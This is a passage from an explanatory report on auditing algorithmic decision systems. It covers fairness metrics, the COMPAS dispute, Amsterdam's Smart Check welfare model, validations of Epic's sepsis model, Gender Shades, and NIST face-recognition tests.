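The health algorithm predicted cost well, but many AI products fail at their intended task, according to *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022). The paper classifies 283 reported failures from 2012 to 2021 and argues that policymakers and critics too readily assume that AI products work. Some tasks are impossible. In 2020, for example, researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that they claimed could infer criminality from a person's face. Changing the target would not make such a tool work, because a face carries no information about criminality. Raji and colleagues conclude that a product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh against its harms and should not be on the market.

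They also criticise audits of hiring tools for focusing on the four-fifths rule and rarely mentioning whether anyone has validated the product. ORCAA's audit of HireVue, for example, left out job performance.

It is sometimes hard to tell a bad proxy from an impossible task. Software that predicts where crimes will happen has to learn from police records, which depend on where officers patrol and which victims come forward. Raji and colleagues call this task practically impossible because accurate data on all crimes does not exist. Although AI models have improved enormously since 2021, they still can't learn from crimes that nobody recorded. If an auditor finds a better target for the system to predict, the developer can retrain the system on it. Otherwise, the organisation should probably stop using the system.

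An ordinary software error is also different, because the program doesn't do what its designers specified. If the health algorithm had added up the wrong column of insurance claims, a programmer could have found the mistake by comparing the code with the specification. The algorithm predicted cost, as its designers had specified, so this comparison would not have revealed the actual problem.

The problem with Idaho's formula for limiting disabled people's Medicaid assistance was closer to an ordinary error. The state based the formula on historical records, but had to throw out two-thirds of them because of data-entry mistakes and figures that made no sense. Raji and colleagues class this as an implementation failure, meaning that a reasonable plan was carried out badly. The officials who heard appeals thought they lacked the authority and expertise to question the formula, so they did not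 correct the results.

### Reviewing a design through documents and interviews

Somebody has to find out what the organisation wanted and how its staff turned that into the variable the system predicts, because testing the code or the accuracy of the predictions will not reveal a wrong target. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) developed a procedure for this in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. They call it "assurance" because they associate "audit" with punishing failures after release. By "third-party" they mean anyone outside the team that builds and runs the system, which could include a contractor the company pays.

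The assessor first identifies people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and members of affected communities. She interviews them about every stage of the system's life, from the original case for building it to monitoring after release, and collects the data, code, models and documentation. She then grades each part of each stage twice, once for how the team worked and once for the result, on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". For example, a team gets the lowest process grade for organisational fit if it never considered how people do the task today. In the final report, she gives the whole system one of four grades, with the lowest meaning she did not have enough access to judge.

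This procedure could plausibly have caught the fault in the health algorithm. Hospital managers would have talked about patients' needs and developers about costs, and the assessor could have asked why they differed.

Kim and colleagues tried the procedure on two systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four employees. They learned that leaders had pushed for the tool partly to show that the business was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the tool was feasible. The developers had not properly consulted the intended users, and a designer described "building something that no one was asking for". The tool was poorly received in testing, and the firm never deployed it.

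The other system helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. Kim and colleagues interviewed seven people. One of them, an end-user, wanted to know how the model affected people later on but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on the model, so some knowledge of the early decisions was lost.

The researchers also presented the procedure to six experts in auditing, assurance or governance. Most thought it was sound and usable, although one found it too high-level and another thought it was less suitable for general-purpose AI. A third expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance.

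These trials show that interviews can uncover bad reasons for building a system, but not that the full procedure works. Kim and colleagues collected no data, performance results or documentation from either system and interviewed nobody from the affected communities. Both reviews were retrospective, and the researchers used the first to design the grading scale that they then applied to it. They describe their evidence as exploratory. Their funders included a centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services. Unlike these trials, the health study had data on the system's scores and the patients' later illnesses, without which nobody could have measured how much the choice of target mattered.

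### Whether auditors may question the objective

An auditor who asks why a hospital predicts cost is close to questioning the hospital's purpose, and Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, want auditors to go that far. They argue that an audit begun after an institution has chosen its objective "may certify an unequal policy with impressive technical documentation". They call this "bias laundering", and it can happen even when the auditor is honest. The institution turns a political choice about what to predict into a technical target, which passes a compliance check and is then presented to the public with an auditor's approval. They want audits to establish who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who bears the errors, and who can contest the results.

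Their main example, the health algorithm, only partly supports them. Obermeyer and colleagues started after the manufacturer had chosen its target and hospitals were using the software, but they still found the fault because they questioned the target. Starting early is worthwhile even so, since a team can abandon a bad idea more easily before building it.

One objection is that choosing policy is not an auditor's job. Voters can remove a government, and a hospital's board answers for its priorities, but auditors are not elected. Two auditors with different politics might also reach opposite conclusions about the same system. One expert interviewed by Kim and colleagues favoured assessing a system against the organisation's own goals, because this motivates the organisation to improve. Jacobs and Wallach argue that people should debate values openly instead of hiding them in mathematics,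 where those affected can't easily join in. On that view, an auditor should reveal the choice of objective but has no special authority to make it.

In the health case, the auditor could respect this limit and still find the fault, because the algorithm's stated purpose was to identify patients with complex health needs. Auditing is harder when the stated purpose is itself the problem. If the hospital had said openly that it wanted to reduce spending, which was part of the programme's aim, predicted cost would have been a much more defensible target. A welfare office might look for people it has overpaid but not for people it has underpaid. If its software was accurate and treated every group alike, an auditor who took the objective as given would pass it.

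Ragnedda and Ruiu are right that a clean report would mislead the public in such cases. But an auditor can prevent that without making policy, by reporting who chose the objective, what the alternatives were and how each would affect people. For example, a board that sees that the Black share of the highest-risk group ranged from 14.1 to 26.7 per cent across the three retrained health models can still choose to predict cost, but it can't pass the choice off as a technical detail. Some official guidance already covers part of this. As Ragnedda and Ruiu note, NIST's risk-management framework is meant to get organisations to document a system's purpose and decide whether AI is appropriate at all, although each organisation makes that judgement itself.

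## Choosing a measure of fairness

An auditor who is satisfied that a system predicts the right thing still has to decide how to compare its treatment of different groups. There are several reasonable measures, and a system that passes on one will often fail on another, so the choice of measure can determine the result of the audit.

### What "fair" can mean

Suppose a welfare office's software flags claimants for investigation, as in the earlier example of overpaid benefits. TP, FP, TN and FN stand for the numbers of true and false positives and true and false negatives in each group. Each measure requires a different quantity to be equal:

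| Measure | What has to be equal | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | (TP + FP) / everyone in the group | The software flags the same share of each group |
| Equal error rates | FP / (FP + TN) and FN / (FN + TP) | It makes both kinds of mistake equally often in each group |
| Equal precision | TP / (TP + FP) | A flag is right equally often in each group |
| Calibration | Among people with score s, the share who have the outcome, for every s | A score of 70 means the same for everyone |
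| Counterfactual fairness | The decision about one person, and the decision had that person belonged to another group | Nobody's group changes their result |

People who favour equal selection rates usually think that groups should share opportunities and burdens in proportion to their size, regardless of how past injustice has affected the data. The four-fifths rule is a loose version of this measure. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) describes the measure as well suited to hiring and university admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime. The measure also ignores who is selected within each group, so an employer could satisfy it by choosing carefully among men and at random among women.

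The nearest legal idea is indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Weerts (2026) explains in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Dutch human rights institute, that an organisation can defend such a practice if its aim is legitimate and the means are suitable and necessary. A gap in selection rates may therefore be evidence of discrimination, but it does not prove it, and Weerts insists that no metric can replace a court's judgement.

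Equal error rates reflect the idea that people who behaved alike should be treated alike. This measure appeals to people harmed by mistakes, such as innocent people under investigation. Differences in error rates can also matter legally. In a 2022 interim ruling, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that exam-surveillance software could discriminate indirectly by race if it detected darker-skinned faces less reliably.

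Equal precision and calibration matter most to the people who use a score, because they need it to mean the same thing for everyone. Calibration is a long-accepted standard in educational and psychological testing. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out that without calibration, a judge would have a reason to read the same score differently depending on the defendant's race.

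A calibrated score can still produce flags that are more precise for one group than for another. Suppose that, in both groups, 50 per cent of people who score 7 and 70 per cent of people who score 9 reoffend, and that the software flags everyone who scores 7 or higher. If most flagged people in group A scored 9 and most flagged people in group B scored 7, the flags will be right more often for group A.

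Counterfactual fairness concerns individuals. For a person with known facts x who belongs to group a, it requires:

probability of a flag, given x = probability of a flag, given x, had the person belonged to group b

Counterfactual fairness requires that a decision would have been the same if the person's sex, race or other protected trait had been different. This is close to the legal idea of direct discrimination, which means treating someone differently because of a protected trait. It appeals to people who see discrimination as a wrong done to a person, regardless of group averages. But testing for it involves more than changing the name on a CV. If a female applicant had been a man, she might also have had fewer career breaks and a different degree, and the comparison has to include those changes. The auditor therefore needs a theory of how a person's sex or race has affected their life.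 Careful analysts could disagree about that, and there is no record of the alternative life to settle the disagreement.

### The COMPAS dispute

These differences became a public controversy in 2016 because of COMPAS, a score Northpointe sold to predict reoffending. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters used a public records request to get the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, then searched court and jail records to see who had been arrested again within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted any score above 4, which Northpointe labels "medium" or "high", as a prediction of reoffending.

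| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Scored medium or high | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the error rates that the score was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have had a medium or high score. Northpointe replied that the score was fair because its precision was about the same for both races, and academic critics added that it was well calibrated. ProPublica answered that this was the view of the judges who use the score, and that defendants wrongly classed as future criminals would see it very differently.

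ProPublica and Northpointe both did their arithmetic correctly. COMPAS gave medium or high scores to 805 Black defendants who were not rearrested. ProPublica divided those 805 by the 1,795 Black defendants who were not rearrested, which gives 45 per cent. Northpointe's measure divides them by all 2,174 Black defendants with medium or high scores, which gives 37 per cent. The corresponding figures for white defendants are 23 and 41 per cent. Black defendants therefore did much worse than white defendants on ProPublica's measure and slightly better on Northpointe's, although both measures count the same errors.

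Some critics objected that ProPublica had set the threshold too low, but Chouldechova found that a large gap in error rates remained at a threshold of 7. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a more serious problem. ProPublica had made a mistake in assembling its data that inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. A wrong base rate distorts precision but has little effect on the false positive rate. The central finding therefore holds, though a new arrest is still a poor record of who has committed a crime.

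### Why the measures conflict

Could Northpointe have satisfied everyone with a better score? Chouldechova showed that it generally could not, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let p be the base rate, PPV the precision, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate. In a group of N people:

- pN people have the outcome, and the software catches (1 − FNR) × pN of them. These are the true positives.
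- Precision fixes the number of false positives for each true positive at (1 − PPV) / PPV.
- The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the (1 − p)N people who do not have the outcome.

Putting these together, and cancelling N:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate, the last two terms are the same for both groups. Their false positive rates can then be equal only if their base rates are also equal, or if a term is zero.

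In a hypothetical case with two groups of 1,000 claimants, the office has overpaid half of group A and a quarter of group B. Its software has a precision of 70 per cent and a false negative rate of 30 per cent for both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Overpaid | 500 | 250 |
| Of these, flagged | 350 | 175 |
| Not overpaid | 500 | 750 |
| Of these, flagged | 150 | 75 |
| Total flagged | 500 | 250 |
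| Precision | 350 / 500 = 70% | 175 / 250 = 70% |
| False positive rate | 150 / 500 = 30% | 75 / 750 = 10% |

The software flags 50 per cent of group A and 25 per cent of group B, and an innocent member of A is three times as likely as an innocent member of B to face an investigation. Suppose the office requires a false positive rate of 10 per cent in A, the same as in B, which allows only 50 wrongful flags in A. If the software still catches 350 overpaid people in A, its precision there has to rise to 87.5 per cent, so a flag against a member of B is much more likely to be wrong than a flag against a member of A. If precision stays at 70 per cent, the software can catch only about 117 of the 500 overpaid people in A, and its false negative rate there rises to 77 per cent.

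By the same arithmetic, if COMPAS had equal precision and equal false negative rates for both groups, base rates of 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants would make the Black false positive rate about 1.6 times the white one. The actual ratio was 1.9, because the software also caught a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended (72 per cent, against 52 per cent of white reoffenders). Some gap was unavoidable once precision was equal, but the formula did not require a gap of that size.

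### When the conflict disappears

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for scores, without assuming any threshold. They set three conditions: the score must be calibrated in each group, people who have the outcome must get the same average score in both groups, and people who do not have the outcome must also get the same average score in both groups. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or if it predicts every person's outcome perfectly. This holds for any method of scoring people, so a judge or a caseworker who replaced the software would face the same limit.

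Equal base rates make it possible to meet all the conditions but do not guarantee it. One way to meet them is to give everybody the same score, which is useless. The formula for yes/no flags also has a small exception, because a tool that never flags anyone wrongly has a false positive rate of zero in every group, even if it misses many true cases. Unflagged people in the two groups would still have different chances of being true cases, so Kleinberg and colleagues' stricter conditions exclude such a tool.

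Real audits rarely demand exact equality, but allowing a small difference between groups helps only when the conflict is small to begin with. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. In the welfare example, base rates of 26 and 25 per cent would give false positive rates of 10.5 and 10 per cent, a difference few people would object to.

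Better prediction can narrow the gap between false positive rates without changing their ratio. If the base rates stay at 50 and 25 per cent but precision rises to 95 per cent, the false positive rates fall to 3.7 and 1.2 per cent. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 2.5, but innocent members of group A are still three times as likely to be flagged as those of group B. An audit that allows a difference of five points would now pass the tool, while one that applies a four-fifths-style ratio to error rates would still fail it.

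### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had to choose a measure of fairness for Smart Check, a system it began designing in 2019 to decide which welfare applications to investigate. The Dutch government resigned in 2021 over a scandal in which the authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, of childcare-benefit fraud. Amsterdam wanted to show that a careful city could do better.

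The city gave its code, and later its test results, to journalists, who published two accounts in 2025. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out the technical analysis, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* covers the politics. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and scored each application on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits. It did not use sex, age or nationality. Investigators could demand bank statements from flagged applicants or visit their homes, but a flag did not mean rejection.

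City officials chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, FP / everyone. They wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and thought that comparing how often flags were wrong said more about efficiency than about harm to vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports calculated the city's measure and three others for the original model:

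| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants come off worse on every line but the last. The city's measure also makes the gap look smaller than the false positive rate does, because it divides by everyone in the group, including people who really did need investigating. These figures imply that about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants in the data needed investigating, against 47 per cent of the Dutch. A group with few innocent members will have few wrongly flagged members, even if the model flags most of the innocent ones. The city's measure is a sensible way to describe the burden on a community, but an innocent applicant would care more about the false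 positive rate. (Lighthouse Reports itself sometimes calls the city's measure the "false positive rate", so it is worth checking what an auditor has divided by.)

The city tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with Western nationality, and men 14 per cent more often than women. The city also ran the same test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they were biased in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals.

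To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases that had deserved investigation counted for less if the applicant was non-Western and for more if the applicant was Western. For cases that had not deserved it, the city did the reverse. This weakened the link in the training data between the circumstances of non-Western applicants and errors, and the gap on the city's measure almost closed. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, and so did the model's existing tendency to flag innocent parents more often than innocent people without children.

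The theorems rule out equality on all the measures of fairness at once, but a model that predicted better could still narrow several gaps together. They therefore do not support Lighthouse Reports' claim that reducing bias on one definition will always increase it on another.

In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It was supposed to reduce the number of investigations but increased it, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The bias had also changed direction. The model now wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

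Part of the failure was probably due to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases had been labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. Chance may have contributed, since there were few wrongly flagged people in each group among the 1,600 applications, and the new applicants may have differed from the old ones. The correction equalised the groups in one set of applications but not in the next.

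Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that had shown enormous bias. The project's manager had wanted perhaps another year of testing, but accepted that the city could not rule out that the model was discriminating. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

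The bias continued after the pilot ended, because the work went back to caseworkers whose decisions the city had already found to be skewed. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, was uneasy about this. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates, had opposed the model for a reason that no fairness measure would have addressed. It wrote in 2022 that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, and that using an algorithm on everyone was therefore disproportionate. Proportionality is also part of the legal test that Weerts describes.

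The city's public description of the model does not reflect the pilot's results. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as "out of use" but still states that it treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### Groups within groups

Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, made another objection before the pilot. Even if the correction removed the bias against migrants overall, he wrote, the model could still discriminate against migrant women. Here are some invented figures for 800 innocent applicants:

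| Wrongly flagged | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 40 of 200 (20%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 60 of 400 (15%) |
| Non-Dutch | 20 of 200 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 60 of 400 (15%) |
| All | 60 of 400 (15%) | 60 of 400 (15%) | 120 of 800 (15%) |

The software wrongly flags non-Dutch women twice as often as non-Dutch men or Dutch women. An auditor who compared only men with women, and Dutch with non-Dutch applicants, would miss this because the rates in each comparison would be equal. The high rate for non-Dutch women is offset by the low rate for non-Dutch men in the total for non-Dutch applicants, and by the low rate for Dutch women in the total for women.

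A score can also do well on a measure of fairness for one trait and badly for another. The precision of COMPAS was similar for Black and white defendants, but ProPublica found that among defendants rated high-risk, 61.2 per cent of men reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5 per cent of women. A judge who treated the rating as equally serious for both sexes would be too harsh on women. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, which Broward County did not use.

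Testing every combination of characteristics soon leaves too few people in each subgroup for reliable results. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and disability status make 80 subgroups. If Amsterdam's 1,600 pilot applications had been spread evenly, each subgroup would have had 20. If the underlying false positive rate were 15 per cent, a subgroup of 20 innocent people would have three wrongly flagged members on average, but one or six would not be surprising. An auditor who ran 80 separate significance tests at the usual 5 per cent level would also expect about four to show a difference by chance, even if the tool treated everyone alike.

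Auditors can limit the problem by choosing in advance the few combinations that past discrimination makes most worrying, and collecting enough cases of each. They can also use software to search for groups that fare unusually badly, as in the Hierarchical Bias-Aware Clustering method described by the City of Amsterdam. A search through many possible groups will nearly always find one that appears to fare badly, so auditors should check any result on new data before reporting it as bias.

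De Zwart argued that checking subgroups for bias never ends, because after migrant women, an auditor could check migrant women in particular postcodes. He is right that no audit can rule out bias against every subgroup. That is a strong argument against certifying a tool as free of bias, but a weaker one for preferring caseworkers, whose decisions have the same problem and are usually harder to test.

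### What to do when nobody agrees on the measure

An auditor who has no agreed measure of fairness can still choose one openly and give reasons. Those reasons should be based on the decision the system informs, especially on how being flagged affects a person. Chouldechova calculates this effect for a simple sentencing rule in which a high score adds a fixed penalty. Among people who do not reoffend, the group with the higher false positive rate receives extra punishment that, on average, equals the penalty multiplied by the gap between the two groups' rates. If a medium or high COMPAS score added a year in prison, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve, on average, about two and a half months more than white defendants who would not reoffend.

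If a flag brings harm, such as detention or a fraud investigation, the false positive rate is a good main measure. If a flag brings help, such as a place on a medical programme, the people the software misses lose out, so the false negative rate matters more. The case for selection rates is stronger for jobs and university places, where past disadvantage may have distorted the records of merit. When a judge or doctor sees the score and makes the decision, the score should at least be calibrated. openresearch.amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), a guide from the city of Amsterdam, arranges questions like these into a "Fairness tree" that leads to a measure.

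Like the pass mark, the main measure should be fixed before the auditor sees the results, and the report should give the other measures as well. According to *Fairness definitions explained and illustrated with examples*, every application requires several metrics, as well as decisions about subgroups and thresholds. Reporting them all has a drawback, because a company can advertise whichever figure flatters it. Naming the main measure in advance makes that harder. For the welfare software in the worked example, the finding might read:

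The main measure is the false positive rate, because an investigation harms people who have done nothing wrong. The tool fails on this measure because the rate is 30 per cent in group A and 10 per cent in group B. Precision is 70 per cent and the false negative rate is 30 per cent in both groups. The tool flags 50 per cent of group A and 25 per cent of group B, which matches their base rates according to past investigations.

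The conflict between fairness measures depends on the groups' base rates, which may be wrong. If investigators used to look harder at group A, they will have found more overpayments there, and the true difference between the groups may be smaller than the recorded one. Amsterdam admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

An audit can find a gap in false positive rates between groups without showing how to close it. Setting a separate threshold for each group could equalise the rates, but it would make a protected trait an explicit factor in the decision. Dutch law allows that only under specific exceptions, such as measures to reduce existing disadvantages of women or ethnic minorities.

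As with the objective, the auditor can explain the options, but the organisation has to answer for the decision. The Alan Turing Institute asks for fairness metrics to be lawful, clearly defined, justifiable and accessible to the people affected. Amsterdam officials had worked on Smart Check for years when the city council first heard of it, in the month the pilot was due to start. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023) is a letter from the city's executive to the local audit office about algorithms in general. In it, the executive accepted that it should itself make decisions about their fairness, and agreed to discuss with the council how certain the city needs to be that an algorithm is not biased.

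## Measuring accuracy with benchmarks made for the application

A tool can treat every group alike and still be wrong too often to be usable. Vendors tend to address this concern with a single figure, such as "90 per cent accurate", but that figure depends heavily on the people in the test.

### Why one accuracy figure says little

Suppose a screening test catches 80 per cent of the people who have a condition and clears 90 per cent of those who don't. A specialist clinic uses it on 1,000 patients, 20 per cent of whom have the condition. A large employer offers it to 1,000 staff, 2 per cent of whom have it.

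| | Clinic | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 200 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 160 | 16 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 of 800 | 98 of 980 |
| Precision | 160 / 240 = 67% | 16 / 114 = 14% |
| Overall accuracy | 880 / 1,000 = 88% | 898 / 1,000 = 90% |

Precision falls when true cases are rarer, as it did for the welfare office, but overall accuracy goes slightly up, because the employer has more healthy people for the test to clear. The general formula is:

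precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Sensitivity is the share of cases the test correctly identifies, here 80 per cent. Specificity is the share of non-cases it correctly rules out, here 90 per cent. The example assumes that both stay the same when the test is used in the office instead of the clinic. This is optimistic, because the staff who are ill probably have milder cases than the clinic's patients.

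Medical researchers often report a different summary, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is useful for comparing models because it does not depend on the threshold or directly on the base rate. For the same reason, a hospital can't use it to work out how many of its alarms will be false.

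### What the benchmark has to fix

An application-specific benchmark is a test set, measure and pass mark built for one use of a system. Its designer has to settle six things:

- Population: whose records or faces are in the test, and how common the outcome is among them. Laboratories do something similar when they set an operational range for DNA software.
- Conditions of use: the camera, the lighting, or the data that staff will really have when the system makes its prediction.
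- Source of the true answers: who decides which patients were ill or which photographs match, and by what rule.
- Threshold: the score at which the system raises an alarm or returns a match.
- Cost of each error: what a miss and a false alarm do to the people involved.
- Pass mark: the result below which the organisation will not use the system.

The cost of errors can help to set the pass mark. If following up a true alarm brings a benefit B and following up a false one costs C, then the alarms do more good than harm only when:

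precision > C / (B + C)

A hospital that considers catching a case ten times as important as avoiding a wasted check would need a precision above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. A police force should require much higher precision, because a false positive could lead it to arrest the wrong person.

### A sepsis alarm that missed two cases in three

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

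Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested that claim in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They used clinical criteria to identify which patients had developed sepsis during 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019, then compared the results with the scores the model had given beforehand. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, it caught 33 per cent of the 2,552 sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709. It raised alarms on 18 per cent of all stays, and 12 per cent of those alarms were right. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received prompt antibiotics from their doctors.

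Epic replied that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it. Results elsewhere did vary. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from outside tests ranging from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

One likely reason for the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect infection, so the model could score well by flagging infections that doctors already suspected. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) also points to Epic's use of a non-clinical definition of sepsis in its own tests.

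### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022 that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still ran the original. Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits in four American health systems. To compare the health systems fairly, they set each one's threshold at the score that caught 60 per cent of the sepsis cases in the test.

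| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis rate among patients tested | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new model beat the old one at every hospital, and Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 proved fairly accurate. But a hospital could not have predicted its own results from another hospital's. MetroHealth had the best AUROC but still got more false alarms per true alarm than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. The right threshold at Emory was more than double the one at Michigan.

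Precision also depends on what counts as one prediction. The table counts each visit once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and staff have to respond to the alarms as they come. Only 3 to 5 per cent of the scores above the threshold were followed by sepsis within 12 hours, so staff would have to manage or silence 21 to 35 alarms for each true case. The imaginary hospital with a pass mark of 9 per cent would accept this model for drawing up a watchlist of patients but reject it as a bedside alarm.

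On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, and excluded from the test anyone who met the sepsis criteria in that time. At Michigan this removed 30 per cent of the sepsis cases. Catching 60 per cent of the remaining cases therefore means catching about 42 per cent of all cases.

The source of the true answers matters just as much. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the same model silently on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in and around Boston, then marked its predictions against three official definitions of sepsis:

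| Definition | Main use | Cases found | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health statistics | 3,881 | 0.85 |

A vendor could truthfully advertise any of the three AUROCs. It could also improve the figure by choosing which patients to include. In two-thirds of these visits, the emergency department sent the patient home. Hardly any of those patients had sepsis, so the model could easily rank them below patients who did. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, for whom a warning would be most useful, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

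Sepsis-3 has another weakness that more data would not fix. Both research teams worked from hospital records, and under this definition a patient has sepsis only if a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics. If every doctor missed a case, the benchmark counts the patient as not having sepsis and the model's correct alarm as a false one, even though hospitals want the alarm for these patients. Wong and colleagues also did not set out to measure whether the alarms save lives, so the evidence for the new model still only covers how well it predicts sepsis.

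### Gender Shades and the make-up of a test set

An auditor can test a sepsis model on the hospital's own patients, but for face analysis someone has to assemble a test set. For years, those test sets contained mostly photographs of light-skinned faces.

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) built a more balanced set for *Gender Shades*. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries they chose for their high share of women in parliament and their range of skin tones. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type using a six-point medical scale, which the researchers split into a lighter half and a darker half. They then ran the portraits through three commercial products that classify faces as male or female.

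| Error rate | Microsoft | IBM | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.7% | 34.5% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 12.0% | 0.7% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 7.1% | 6.0% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

Darker-skinned women made up 4.4 per cent of one standard test set of the time. A product could misclassify a third of them and lose about one and a half percentage points of overall accuracy, which few buyers would notice.

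The set has limits as a benchmark. Official portraits are sharp and well lit, the researchers assigned each person one of two sexes from names and appearance, and there was no threshold or pass mark based on a particular use of the software. Buolamwini and Gebru corrected the mix of people but didn't tailor the rest of the benchmark to an application. That was enough to expose the problem, and the companies did better in later re-tests. The results also measure how well software guesses a person's sex, not how well it recognises who somebody is, which is the task police forces care about.

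### American tests of face recognition

NIST runs the main public tests of face recognition, and developers from around the world submit their algorithms. In a one-to-many search, the software compares a new photograph with a gallery of known people and returns those who look similar enough. It makes a false positive if it returns somebody when the person in the photograph isn't in the gallery.

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes a test with a gallery of about 350,000 people from four regions of the world. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 2 in 1,000 searches for East European women produce a false positive, then applies that threshold to everyone. With one algorithm, the false positive rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European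 women. The gap between groups therefore depends heavily on which algorithm a police force buys.

Part of such a gap comes from the gallery. The chance of a false positive grows with the number of similar people in it, roughly as follows:

false positive rate for a group ≈ number of the group's members in the gallery × chance that two members of the group falsely match

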